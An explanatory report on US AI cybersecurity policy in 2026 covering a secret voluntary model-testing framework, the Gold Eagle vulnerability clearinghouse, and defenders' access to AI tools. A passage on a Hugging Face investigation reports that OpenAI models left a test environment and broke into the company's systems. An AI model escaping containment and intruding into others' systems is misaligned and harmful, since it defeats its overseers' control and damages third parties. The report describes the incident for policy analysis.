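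The order calls for rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats, intellectual property and what the government may do with the model. Those rules are supposed to be in the framework, which the White House has not published. According to the Congressional Research Service, participating companies may face probing questions about a model's design, its training data and the results of their own attempts to break it. The service also warned that collecting such details in federal systems could make those systems a target.

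The order lets the government have the model for at most 30 days before the developer shares it with "other trusted partners," who get it before the public does. News reports often leave out this stage and describe the period as 30 days before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to a group of banks and software companies on October 31, the government could get it as early as October 1. Those partners would then use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. The order does not say how long partners should have the model before its public release.

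Developers and the government choose the trusted partners together, and nobody has published criteria for the choice. A partner with early access can repair its software before attackers get a similar tool, and it can start building products before its competitors. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify. The Center for American Progress described a hypothetical case in which an administration grants early access to one political party's national committee and refuses the other's. There is no sign that this has happened, but published criteria would make it much harder to do. The Federation of American Scientists wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, to write the criteria.

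### If the government objects, or runs out of time

The order has no procedure for cases where the 30-day period ends before the tests are finished, or while the government and the developer are still arguing. It gives the agencies no veto and no way to extend the period, and it states that nothing in the section on testing authorizes a mandatory license or approval for new models. On paper, a developer can therefore release the model over the government's objections, as the Brennan Center complained. The center said it was "anybody's guess" what would happen in either case.

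The administration's reply, which Cairncross gave in Las Vegas, is that mandatory rules would harm the industry and soon be obsolete. The order's opening similarly attributes American leadership in AI to the refusal to burden companies with regulation. Neither argument is a reason for the framework to lack a public procedure for disagreements, which would not need to change with each new model.

Within two weeks of the signing, the government showed that it could stop a release by other means. On June 12 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Another company had apparently warned of a loophole in the models' safeguards. The bureau gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, and the models were suspended worldwide as a result, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum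 of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), filed in the nonprofit's lawsuit for documents about the program. The bureau relied on export-control powers that it had not previously used to control access to a model. It lifted the controls on June 30.

The suspension also affected defenders. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5, DiMolfetta reported.

On June 26, OpenAI announced that it would limit its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI made the models generally available on July 9, a day after Axios reported that the administration had approved the release.

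The Center for American Progress concluded from these events that the program was voluntary "in name only" and amounted to a licensing system. The order's wording leaves room for such a system, because its ban on mandatory licensing covers only what the testing section authorizes, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including export controls. OpenAI also had a good reason to agree to the request after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, although nobody has shown that officials threatened the company.

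Still, both cases came before the framework existed. A finished procedure might make such sudden interventions rarer, since officials would learn about a model's abilities before its release. It might also make requests like the one to OpenAI routine. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which has happened, because the text is secret and no public case shows how the government handles an objection under it. A developer can probably ignore mild concerns, but the events of June suggest that seriously alarmed officials will intervene even though the framework is voluntary.

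A bill in Congress, Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, would replace voluntary access for testing with a mandatory NSA review backed by penalties, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). This would close a gap identified by the Congressional Research Service, which noted that the current program does not cover major developers that decline to join. The service also warned that the program could miss risks if the definition of a covered model is too narrow or the review too short.

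The August decision to leave out open-weight models creates another gap. The order itself does not exempt them. The NSA can still test an open-weight model once it is public, but by then attackers have it too.

### The framework of August 1

On August 3 a White House official said the voluntary framework "was complete by the deadline," according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

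Officials had invited those three companies and Meta to the August 4 meeting, according to Channel Insider's *White House Meets OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic on AI Cyber Tests* (2026), which cited Reuters. Microsoft also attended, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

It is less certain how finished the program was. Forlini described the document at the meeting as a current draft and wrote that it was unclear whether the framework was final. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the four invited companies had not seen its details before that day. Companies that commented on a draft may not have seen the final version. The official's statement was also about the framework, and the order lists the classified benchmark as a separate task. Faegre Drinker wrote that the benchmark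 had appeared to fall behind schedule before the White House said the framework was on time. Without a working benchmark, the NSA would have no agreed way to decide which models the framework covers.

The White House had no legal need to keep the whole program secret. As Protect Democracy argued in court, the order classifies the benchmark but has no provision for classifying the framework. The White House official accepted the distinction but told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, found it baffling that the country would have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The free-market Cato Institute (2026) also complained that the public would not learn the criteria, the participants or the reasoning behind any result.

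Smaller developers complained, more practically, that they might have to decide whether to join a program whose terms they had not seen, while their largest competitors had helped to shape it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported critics' fear that the government was quietly deciding who would get a head start. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) said officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the preview. Forlini's sources said a variety of smaller companies did attend, so the exclusion was probably not complete.

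The secrecy also makes the program less useful to customers. Channel Insider noted that the government had not disclosed how developers must respond to problems found in testing, or whether buyers would be told about them. A hospital choosing an AI tool cannot judge how secure a model is by whether its developer takes part.

### The NSA's part, and who takes part now

Before the order, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST, did most government testing of new models. Its predecessor had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and CAISI announced similar ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* reported that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

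The order gave CAISI no direct role despite its experience, and gave NIST as a whole only a consulting one. Officials then told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited the Wall Street Journal. On June 26, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser about the reported halt (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not require public results, but CAISI could publish findings, whereas the NSA's benchmark is classified from the start.

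The NSA wants more access to AI models than the order provides. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said at an event in Maryland on August 27. The order offers access only to covered models, and only if their developers agree. Kosiba seems to have meant models the agency could use in its own work as well as those it would test. The NSA was already trying out Mythos, according to a New York Times report that DiMolfetta cited, to test the defenses of US military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

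This arrangement is unusual because the agency judges which models are dangerous, gets early access to them, and has its own uses for models that are good at breaking into networks. A strong argument for involving it is that it has more relevant expertise than almost any other part of the government. The framework's rules on use determine whether the agency may use a model submitted for testing to prepare operations abroad, but only the government and the companies it has briefed know those rules.

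No developer is publicly known to have submitted a model under the August framework. DiMolfetta wrote that Kosiba's remarks did not establish that the program was fully operational. The companies with the closest known ties to government testing are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The government worked with Anthropic on the security of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6, and Google said on July 21 that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. All of this happened before the framework was ready. Microsoft and xAI have agreements with CAISI, which are separate from the framework. According to *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026), Meta was a holdout in June, when the White House urged it to submit its models for review. Meta went to the August meeting, but attending did not commit a company to anything. As of October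 13, the public still did not know which models the framework covers or which companies had seen it, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

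## Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws

The June order directed the Treasury to set up Gold Eagle as a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. It collects reports of flaws, which people increasingly find with AI, and is supposed to merge duplicates, check which flaws are real, rank them and get them repaired. Participation is voluntary. When the White House announced Gold Eagle on July 14, it said the clearinghouse was already taking in and ranking reports, but gave no figures. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reported that it was still unclear how much value the program would create.

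### Who runs it and who takes part

The Treasury houses Gold Eagle, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration did not specify at the launch which agency would oversee daily operations.

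Much of the technical work falls to Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Since 1988, its CERT Coordination Center has been a go-between for people who find flaws and the companies that have to fix them. Since 2020 it has done this through a website called VINCE, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment, according to *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) by the law firm K&L Gates. As a federally funded research center, the institute must stay independent and generally may not compete with private companies, which makes it easier for them to trust it with details of their software. But the Defense Department sponsors the institute, and such centers can work for other agencies only within limits. K&L Gates advised companies to watch how the Treasury directs the institute's work.

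The Treasury's leadership makes some sense, since large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. But Katie Moussouris, a longtime specialist in vulnerability disclosure who runs Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that the Treasury had "neither the coordination mission nor those relationships" that CERT and CISA have built with researchers and software makers over decades. This may matter little when researchers report flaws, since they deal with CERT as before, but it matters more if the Treasury decides which flaws take priority, because maintainers can ignore a ranking they don't trust.

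The White House described the participants as "open-source software partners and American critical infrastructure companies" but declined to name them, according to a CNN report in Egypt Independent's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026). Cairncross said developers of open-source AI models were also taking part but did not name them, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Anthropic has said it would participate, and a senior official told reporters that the search for flaws would also use closed models such as Mythos.

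### The path of one report

A researcher whose AI tool finds a flaw in an open-source program can report it through VINCE, which is open to anyone. Accounts differ on what happens next. K&L Gates described Gold Eagle as a separate platform that gathers AI-generated reports and passes selected ones to VINCE. An editor at the institute told Cybersecurity Dive that VINCE itself would take in the large volume of reports and use AI to rank them for CERT's staff. GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* quotes CISA calling Gold Eagle "a powerful additional source of vulnerability reporting." That description fits K&L Gates's account better. The route could have legal consequences, because a report to a university center may not count as sharing information with the government.

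Gold Eagle then has to merge the report with any others about the same flaw. A CISA fact sheet of August 14 mentions software for this, but officials have not explained how it recognizes that two reports, perhaps from different AI tools, describe the same flaw. Officials also want to prevent duplicates by coordinating who scans which program, but they have not said how participants would learn what others are scanning.

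Next, someone has to confirm that the flaw is real, usually by reproducing it. Officials have promised validation without saying who does it or how much proof it requires. CERT and CISA already share a method for ranking flaws, called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization. It sorts flaws by urgency instead of giving them numerical scores, using questions such as whether attackers are already exploiting them. K&L Gates found no guidance on how Gold Eagle ranks flaws.

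"A team of industry and government engineers" is responsible for the repair, the senior official said. It is not public how many engineers there are, who pays them, or whether they would write the patch for a volunteer who has no time. Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and does not order companies to fix anything, so the maintainers of the water utilities' program could leave the flaw unfixed.

If a patch is written, utilities still have to hear about it. In July, Gold Eagle's administrators were still building a system to tell affected organizations about flaws without leaking them. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) listed questions the announcement left open, including how long only participants would know about a flaw, which details would be released afterward, and whether a software company could warn customers outside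 the program. The law firm also found that the announcement didn't say whether infrastructure operators would commit to installing patches. A small utility therefore can't tell whether Gold Eagle would warn it early, send it the patch, or leave it to learn about the flaw from the news.

### Why maintainers need a filter

AI companies and independent researchers often point similar models at the same popular programs, so they find many of the same flaws. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in open-source software. Between September 8 and November 2, the number of entries marked as duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by the security firm VulnCheck. That is over a fifth of the 7,349 entries. VulnCheck had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely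 somebody else is to find and fix the flaw first.

Maintainers have to read all these reports, including the wrong ones. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer program curl, said on November 6 that he had received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analyzed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Since October 26, curl has required reports of low and medium severity to be filed publicly, because of what the project called an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. *Glasswing* (KIberblick, 2026), an article on a German website about AI, linked this to the burden AI scanning puts on maintainers.

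Moussouris thought a clearinghouse could help here if it checked reports, removed duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected. She was less hopeful about coordinating the scans, since this "only works on the people inside the tent" and researchers elsewhere will keep scanning whatever they like. She said a more realistic gain would be to stop federal agencies from duplicating each other's scans.

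Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the security firm Chainguard, called the worry about validation "probably a bit outdated" in August because organizations had become better at separating real flaws from AI-generated nonsense. The curl reports suggest he was too optimistic, although they concern a single project. Outside security firms confirm that about 94% of the Anthropic findings they check are real flaws. But Anthropic also sends many findings straight to maintainers, some of whom ask for unchecked reports. Human checking seems to work well, but there is not enough of it. Moussouris said CERT lacked the funding for the analysts a program of this size needs. Without them, reports could wait weeks or months in VINCE.

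The government may have more to offer in the later steps. It knows which industries foreign hackers and criminal gangs target, so it can tell maintainers which flaws to fix first. It can also tell operators what to do when they can't install a patch, as is common with custom-built industrial systems. Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, expected the main beneficiaries to be local governments and other small operators that can't find such flaws themselves.

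Critics doubt that this requires a new federal program. Alex Stamos, the security chief of Corridor, a firm that secures AI-written code, said the private sector was already "doing a great job" and that Congress had made CISA responsible for raising awareness of flaws. He wanted the government to restaff that agency. Private programs include the Linux Foundation's Akrites, Chainguard's Athena, and Lightwell, from IBM and Red Hat. Akrites and Athena involve leading AI companies and members of Anthropic's Project Glasswing. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026), written before Gold Eagle launched, preferred decentralized disclosure to a state-run clearinghouse and cited Glasswing as the model.

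CISA says Gold Eagle supplements these efforts and does not replace them. The critics are right that the private programs have more of the necessary people and models. But several private programs can send the same report to one maintainer, and Glasswing's backlog shows that decentralized disclosure has not solved the problem. The strongest argument for Gold Eagle is that it could link these programs to the thousands of organizations that belong to none of them.

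### The danger of a shared list

A clearinghouse has to store details of unfixed flaws. Moussouris asked why attackers would break into more than a thousand projects and companies when they could "hit the bug jackpot all in one place." Her firm, Luta Security, also noted that CISA had left keys to its Amazon cloud accounts in a public code repository for six months. That incident did not involve Gold Eagle, but companies will remember it when deciding whether to send the government their unfixed flaws.

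Attackers with good AI models can find some of these flaws themselves, so a stolen list is less valuable than it once would have been. They could still use it to skip the search and see which flaws the government considers most serious. The NSA's own hacking is also a concern, as it is with the testing of models, because the launch announcement does not address whether an agency may use a reported flaw before the patch is ready.

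Releasing the patch can also help attackers find the flaw, and they can now use AI to write an exploit within minutes of a flaw's discovery, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Organizations that are slow to install the patch give attackers more time to attack them.

On November 8, VulnCheck published a batch of vulnerabilities in OpenEMR, a free health records program that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use, and set up decoy installations in seven countries. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers began exploiting five of the flaws within 24 hours. The decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks over 23 days. Attacks on decoys don't show how many clinics attackers broke into, but a clinic that had put off the update would have been open to the same attacks.

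Keeping flaws secret for longer would be difficult. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the time maintainers have before the company publishes a flaw. For flaws reported from January 1, 2027, the limit falls from 90 days to 30 for serious ones and 45 for the rest. The old limit was based on the assumption that a flaw would stay private for months, but Anthropic now sees other people rediscover the same flaws more often. After a patch comes out, Anthropic will withhold the full technical details for 30 days, down from 45.

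These deadlines could clash with Gold Eagle's. If the clearinghouse wanted to keep a flaw secret for 60 days while utilities prepared, a company with a 30-day limit might publish first. Anthropic will negotiate a longer period for hard-to-update software, including critical infrastructure, so this clash is avoidable. Other companies may have different rules, and Gold Eagle has not published any.

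### Finding outruns fixing

AI models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The number of publicly recorded vulnerabilities, each of which gets an identifier called a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), has also risen. VulnCheck counted 100,222 new CVEs in 2026 by November 13, and another count the next morning was 97,664, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). There were 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the increase to AI.

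Repairs have not kept up, at least where outsiders can measure them. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these figures for open-source software:

| Stage | Findings as of November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Models found a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed it as real | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report | 5,087, of which 3,225 came directly from Anthropic and may include false alarms |
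| Maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a patch | 629 |

Delays occur at both review and patching. More than 31,000 findings have had no outside review, and Anthropic says human review is the step that limits its pace. Maintainers acknowledged about 71% of the reports they received but patched only about 12%, either because they lack time for the repairs or because they disagree that the flaws need them. Removing duplicates would save maintainers some reading, but someone would still have to write the patches.

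VulnCheck's review is harsher. The company counted only 217 flaws that the ledger marks as fixed, 15 more than in September, and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. KIberblick checked the review against the dashboard and found that VulnCheck had left out patches that maintainers had released but the ledger had not marked as "fixed." The figures also exclude flaws that Glasswing partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own products. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain some of its tone. Its main point still holds on Anthropic's more generous count, by which nearly nine in ten reported flaws had no known patch.

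Checking flaws carefully before reporting them may make fixes more likely. The website KIberblick runs its own AI-assisted search for flaws, confirms every finding, and attaches a proof that the maintainer can follow. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The sample is tiny and the website is describing its own service, but the result supports Gold Eagle focusing on validation before it tries to handle more reports.

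### Why ranking may matter more than volume

VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of known flaws, and in July it found that they had exploited only about 1% of those discovered by AI (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*).

Maintainers had fixed 217 of the 5,083 flaws (217 fixed plus 4,866 reported), or about 4%. If attackers use 1.4% of the 100,000 flaws recorded in a year, they use about 1,400. If people could repair only 4%, or 4,000 flaws, and chose them at random, they would fix about 56 of the 1,400 that attackers use. Doubling the number of repairs would raise that to 112. With a perfect ranking, those 4,000 repairs would cover all 1,400 and 2,600 other flaws.

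Real rankings are much worse than that, because nobody knows in advance which flaws attackers will choose. Severity labels from AI tools are a poor guide. In one analysis that KIberblick cited, Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Evidence of actual attacks is a better guide, but it comes late and has gaps. Baines found that CISA's catalog of flaws known to be exploited included none of the eight OpenEMR flaws that attackers had used against the decoys.

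The two percentages also come from different groups of flaws. The 4% covers open-source flaws that one company reported, many of them since September, so some maintainers have had little time to respond. With Anthropic's count of 629 patches, the rate is about 12%, and repairs chosen at random would cover about 170 of the 1,400. The 1.4% applies to all publicly recorded flaws, many of which already have a patch when the record appears. For those flaws, the hard part is getting organizations to install the patch.

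The figure of 1,400 is uncertain. If the total number of flaws doubled and the share exploited stayed the same, the number of exploited flaws must have roughly doubled too, but Britain's cyber agency had seen no comparable rise by early November. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, counted 674 newly listed exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, a pace that would give about 900 by mid-November. The site advises against dividing exploited flaws by recorded ones. The recorded total has grown partly because more organizations can now issue CVE identifiers. On the other hand, attacks that nobody notices appear in neither count, and AI may make it worthwhile to exploit flaws that attackers used to ignore.

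This does little to weaken the case for ranking flaws, since the exploited share is small by any of these counts. Andersen, who praised Gold Eagle at Black Hat, also called there for "ruthless prioritization," according to the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*.

### Continuous patching

A good ranking only helps organizations that act on it quickly. On September 8, Colleen Ferranti of the FBI's cyber division said that organizations could no longer patch once a quarter and should patch continuously, starting with the riskiest flaws (Starks, 2026, *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries*). Under a quarterly schedule, a clinic that had just finished its updates when the OpenEMR flaws became public could have stayed exposed for three months.

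But hospitals and power companies often can't install every patch at once. The FBI's advice is more practical if they install a few urgent patches within days and leave the rest for scheduled maintenance. Gold Eagle could provide the reliable information they would need about which patches are urgent.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs warned that Gold Eagle "risks optimizing the wrong bottleneck," as quoted in CPO Magazine's *New White House AI Platform to Foster Public-Private Coordination on Security Vulnerabilities*. He said security teams already had more repairs than they could complete before AI added to them, and coordination would not give them more engineers or maintenance windows. He pointed out that federal agencies have binding deadlines to fix the more than 1,600 flaws in CISA's catalog, yet audits keep finding some still open after the deadline. A small utility in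 a voluntary program can't be expected to do better. Krell wanted the government to pay for repairs, support open-source maintainers and send technical help to infrastructure operators. The White House said Gold Eagle would use the government's existing resources.

### No published results

Gold Eagle does not appear to have published any results by early December. No public count exists of the reports it has received, the duplicates it has removed or the flaws its engineers have repaired, and no company has been publicly credited with a fix that came through it. Some successes may be secret because naming a flaw before utilities have installed the patch would help attackers. Publishing totals would carry much less risk, and Anthropic publishes its own totals while withholding the details of unrepaired flaws.

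In August, Moussouris urged the government to record a baseline right away, "or nobody will ever know if this helped." The most useful measures would be how long it takes to patch a reported flaw and how long it then takes to install the patch, before and after July. Installation times are harder to obtain because most private operators don't have to report them, but they come closest to measuring whether Gold Eagle makes anyone safer.

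## Access to AI tools for defenders

Gold Eagle collects flaws that people have already found. Defenders also want to use AI to search their own code for flaws and investigate break-ins, but the best models for this are the hardest to get. Developers restrict models that can find a flaw and explain how to exploit it, because these models are just as useful to attackers. They may limit who can use a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos, its model for finding and exploiting software flaws. They may instead release a model widely with guardrails that block requests resembling an attack.

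Both restrictions also affect defenders. A rural hospital is unlikely to be among the chosen users, and a security team that submits an attacker's commands for analysis can be mistaken for the attacker.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its security team investigated the break-in and why the first AI services the team tried did not help.

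The team already used a language model to separate real warnings from everyday noise in the company's security data, and a combination of warnings revealed the break-in. The team then had to work through a log of more than 17,000 events to build a timeline, list the passwords and keys the intruder had touched, find traces to search for on other machines, and tell real damage from decoys. At ten seconds per event, one person would need about 47 hours to read the log once, and any stolen key would keep working until somebody canceled it.

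The team wanted AI agents to do this reading and first tried frontier models from commercial providers it did not name. The requests included large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' guardrails blocked them because, Hugging Face wrote, the guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker." The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on its own computers. The agents did in hours what would usually take days. Running the model in-house also kept the credentials in the log from going to an outside company.

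Fortune (2026) reported that the choice of a Chinese model got more attention than the attack. The choice was awkward for an administration that wants the world to prefer American open models. Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack, and added that it was not arguing against safety measures on commercial services. It did not say how much time it lost to the blocked requests, but the delay was probably short, since the analysis took only hours.

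Hugging Face was also unusually well placed to find a substitute, because AI models are its business. Under the disclosure, one reader asked whether a company without large servers could do the same, and another replied that four small AI computers would be enough. Even if that is right, someone has to set up the model and know what to ask it, and a small hospital can't arrange that during an attack.

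### CISA's access to Mythos

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on April 21, two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, that CISA still did not have access to the model, although Anthropic had briefed the agency on what it could do. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) reported that the government's fight with Anthropic and a year of cuts at CISA had complicated its response to Mythos. CISA would lead efforts to bring such tools to water and gas suppliers. The fight alone does not explain CISA's lack of access, since the NSA was using Mythos in April despite the dispute.

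On June 11, Kelley reported that White House officials were still discussing access for CISA. But *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on June 17 that the agency had received the model about a week earlier, roughly nine weeks after the model was announced. The White House had not given CISA clear guidance on how to use it.

By early July, CISA was using Mythos to scan government code for flaws, according to a Reuters report carried by Insurance Journal, *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026). The team doing the scans also runs hacking exercises across the government. Two of the report's three unnamed sources said the scans had already found many flaws. Reuters could not establish how much code the team had scanned or how serious the flaws were.

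CISA was already using Mythos when officials spoke in Las Vegas in August, but the discussions in June were about scanning agencies' networks. A network scan examines running machines and can find bad settings and outdated software as well as flaws in code. CISA does not appear to have confirmed that it uses Mythos for such scans. The attacks that officials described in the fall mostly relied on weak passwords and badly configured systems, and a scan of source code would miss most of those weaknesses.

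### The June 5 memorandum

The president gave a broader order for military and intelligence staff. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5, tells national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff "without delay." It gave them 120 days, until October 3, to change their purchasing so that they could quickly bring in new models from several vendors. Its stated aim is to close the gap between what the public can use and what national security staff can use.

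It also requires agencies to make sure, through contracts or other means, that no vendor can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. A Pentagon security team might use such a contract to avoid the refusals that Hugging Face met. But a contract with the vendor doesn't protect against the government's own restrictions on a model. Less than three weeks later, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported such a restriction.

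The memorandum provided no new money. It gave officials until September 3 to produce a plan for more computing power and a test range where agencies could try out AI systems before relying on them. Both depend on funds from Congress. It is not publicly clear whether agencies met the September and October deadlines, or how many more employees now have a frontier model.

### Hospitals, banks and utilities

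The June 2 executive order, published in the Federal Register, also requires CISA to "facilitate access to cybersecurity tools and services" for civilian defenders: federal agencies, state and local authorities, and infrastructure operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The tools can include covered frontier models "where appropriate."

This promise is weak because CISA could facilitate access by negotiating discounts or publishing a list of products, without paying for anything. The part about frontier models also depends on the NSA first designating some of them as covered. Around the time of the signing, CISA's acting director said the agency was preparing a binding directive on AI-enabled threats, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026), but such a directive would not give hospitals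 access to a model. No hospital, bank or utility is publicly known to have received a covered model through the order.

Some operators got access from AI companies instead. The organizations Anthropic added to its Mythos program in June included some in water and healthcare, though they were spread across more than 15 countries. On September 3, a week after the companies' open letter called for wider access, OpenAI announced Daybreak for America. The program is meant to give local governments, water systems, electricity providers and regional banks access to OpenAI's models, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). OpenAI also planned a six-month pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which shares warnings among state and local governments. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the center would train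 and support a group of water utilities and other public bodies.

The Energy Department funds a more traditional program in which the American Public Power Association, which represents local utilities, assesses its members' cybersecurity and rates them diamond, platinum or gold. S&P Global (2026) reported that the association had extended the application deadline through July. The assessment can show a utility where its security is weak, but it does not give the utility an AI tool.

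### The pilot projects

The administration itself is trying to reach small operators through pilot projects. Cairncross described the plan when the White House began to carry out its March strategy, and said the first participants would be the water sector in Texas, the beef industry in South Dakota and rural hospitals. He wanted "solutions at cost" that could work on a larger scale, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

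The water pilot, Project Watershed 250, started on August 31 and lasts six months. It offers Texas utilities free cybersecurity and AI tools (Sabin, 2026, *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems*). Thirteen companies provide the services, including Microsoft, Google, Palo Alto Networks, Dragos and Reflection AI, whose chief executive had appeared with Cairncross in Las Vegas. Anthropic and OpenAI are not on the list. CISA and the Environmental Protection Agency are partners, and a state agency, Texas Cyber Command, oversees the work. The White House had been planning the pilot for months. When it began, at least 12 states were dealing with suspected Iranian attacks on water systems.

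Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to lead “Project Watershed 250” cybersecurity pilot* refers to the water systems that 31 million Texans depend on. That figure is about the population of the whole state, so it doesn't show how many utilities have joined. The pilot has the more modest stated purpose of finding out "what works," according to CyberScoop's *‘Watershed 250’ test program in Texas looks to private sector*.

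*White House plans to take water cyber pilot into other sectors* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on September 10 that Cairncross wanted to extend the water pilot to other sectors. A hospital pilot followed in late October. *White House takes Texas water cybersecurity model to rural hospitals* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that this pilot, Project Lifeline 250, would give hospitals in South Carolina free cybersecurity help. Neither pilot appears to have published results by early December. That is unsurprising for the hospital pilot, which was newer, but the lack of results from the water pilot makes it hard to justify copying it.

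On September 29, Cairncross told a telecommunications industry event that the government was working with operators to get AI models "deployed throughout sectors as quickly as possible," and that he believed the effort was "functioning well." In the remarks reported in *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026), he gave neither the number of operators nor an example of an attack that the models had stopped. Two days later he warned again against overregulation, so voluntary projects will likely remain the administration's main way of reaching these operators.

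Some members of Congress want to spend more through the AI Cyber Defense Act, a bipartisan House bill that would create a $100 million pilot at CISA to give infrastructure operators free access to frontier models (Starks, 2026, *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal*). The country has roughly 50,000 community water systems, so if they alone shared the money equally, each would get about $2,000.

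### The proposed incubator

In September, the White House was also considering a government-led incubator for cybersecurity startups to develop new tools. ONCD had drafted an executive order for it, according to Bloomberg's report in Claims Journal. One version of the draft called it a cyber foundry. Officials hoped to attract private venture capital and compared the idea to what happened in Israel, where veterans of a military intelligence unit founded several large security companies. The US government already has a research agency and an investment fund that support security technology, but neither deals only with cybersecurity.

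The draft would also combine existing government training programs into an academy, which could eventually ease the shortage of skilled staff at CISA and other agencies. It was unclear whether Trump would sign the order, and a White House spokesperson called any discussion of it speculation. Even if he signed it soon, new companies would need years to develop products, while officials were warning of attacks within months. Investors also prefer startups whose customers have money, so small utilities would benefit only if the incubator steered startups toward serving them.

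| Measure | Who pays | What defenders had received by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos for CISA | Not clear | Access since about June 10; scans of government code had found many flaws by July |
| Order's clause on hospitals, banks and utilities | Existing budgets | No operator publicly known to have received a covered model |
| June 5 memorandum | Existing budgets; the test range needs funds from Congress | Not clear; the NSA already had Mythos in April |
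| Project Watershed 250 | Companies supply the services, which are free to utilities | Running since August 31; number of utilities not clear |
| Project Lifeline 250 | Free to hospitals; source of funds not clear | Not clear |
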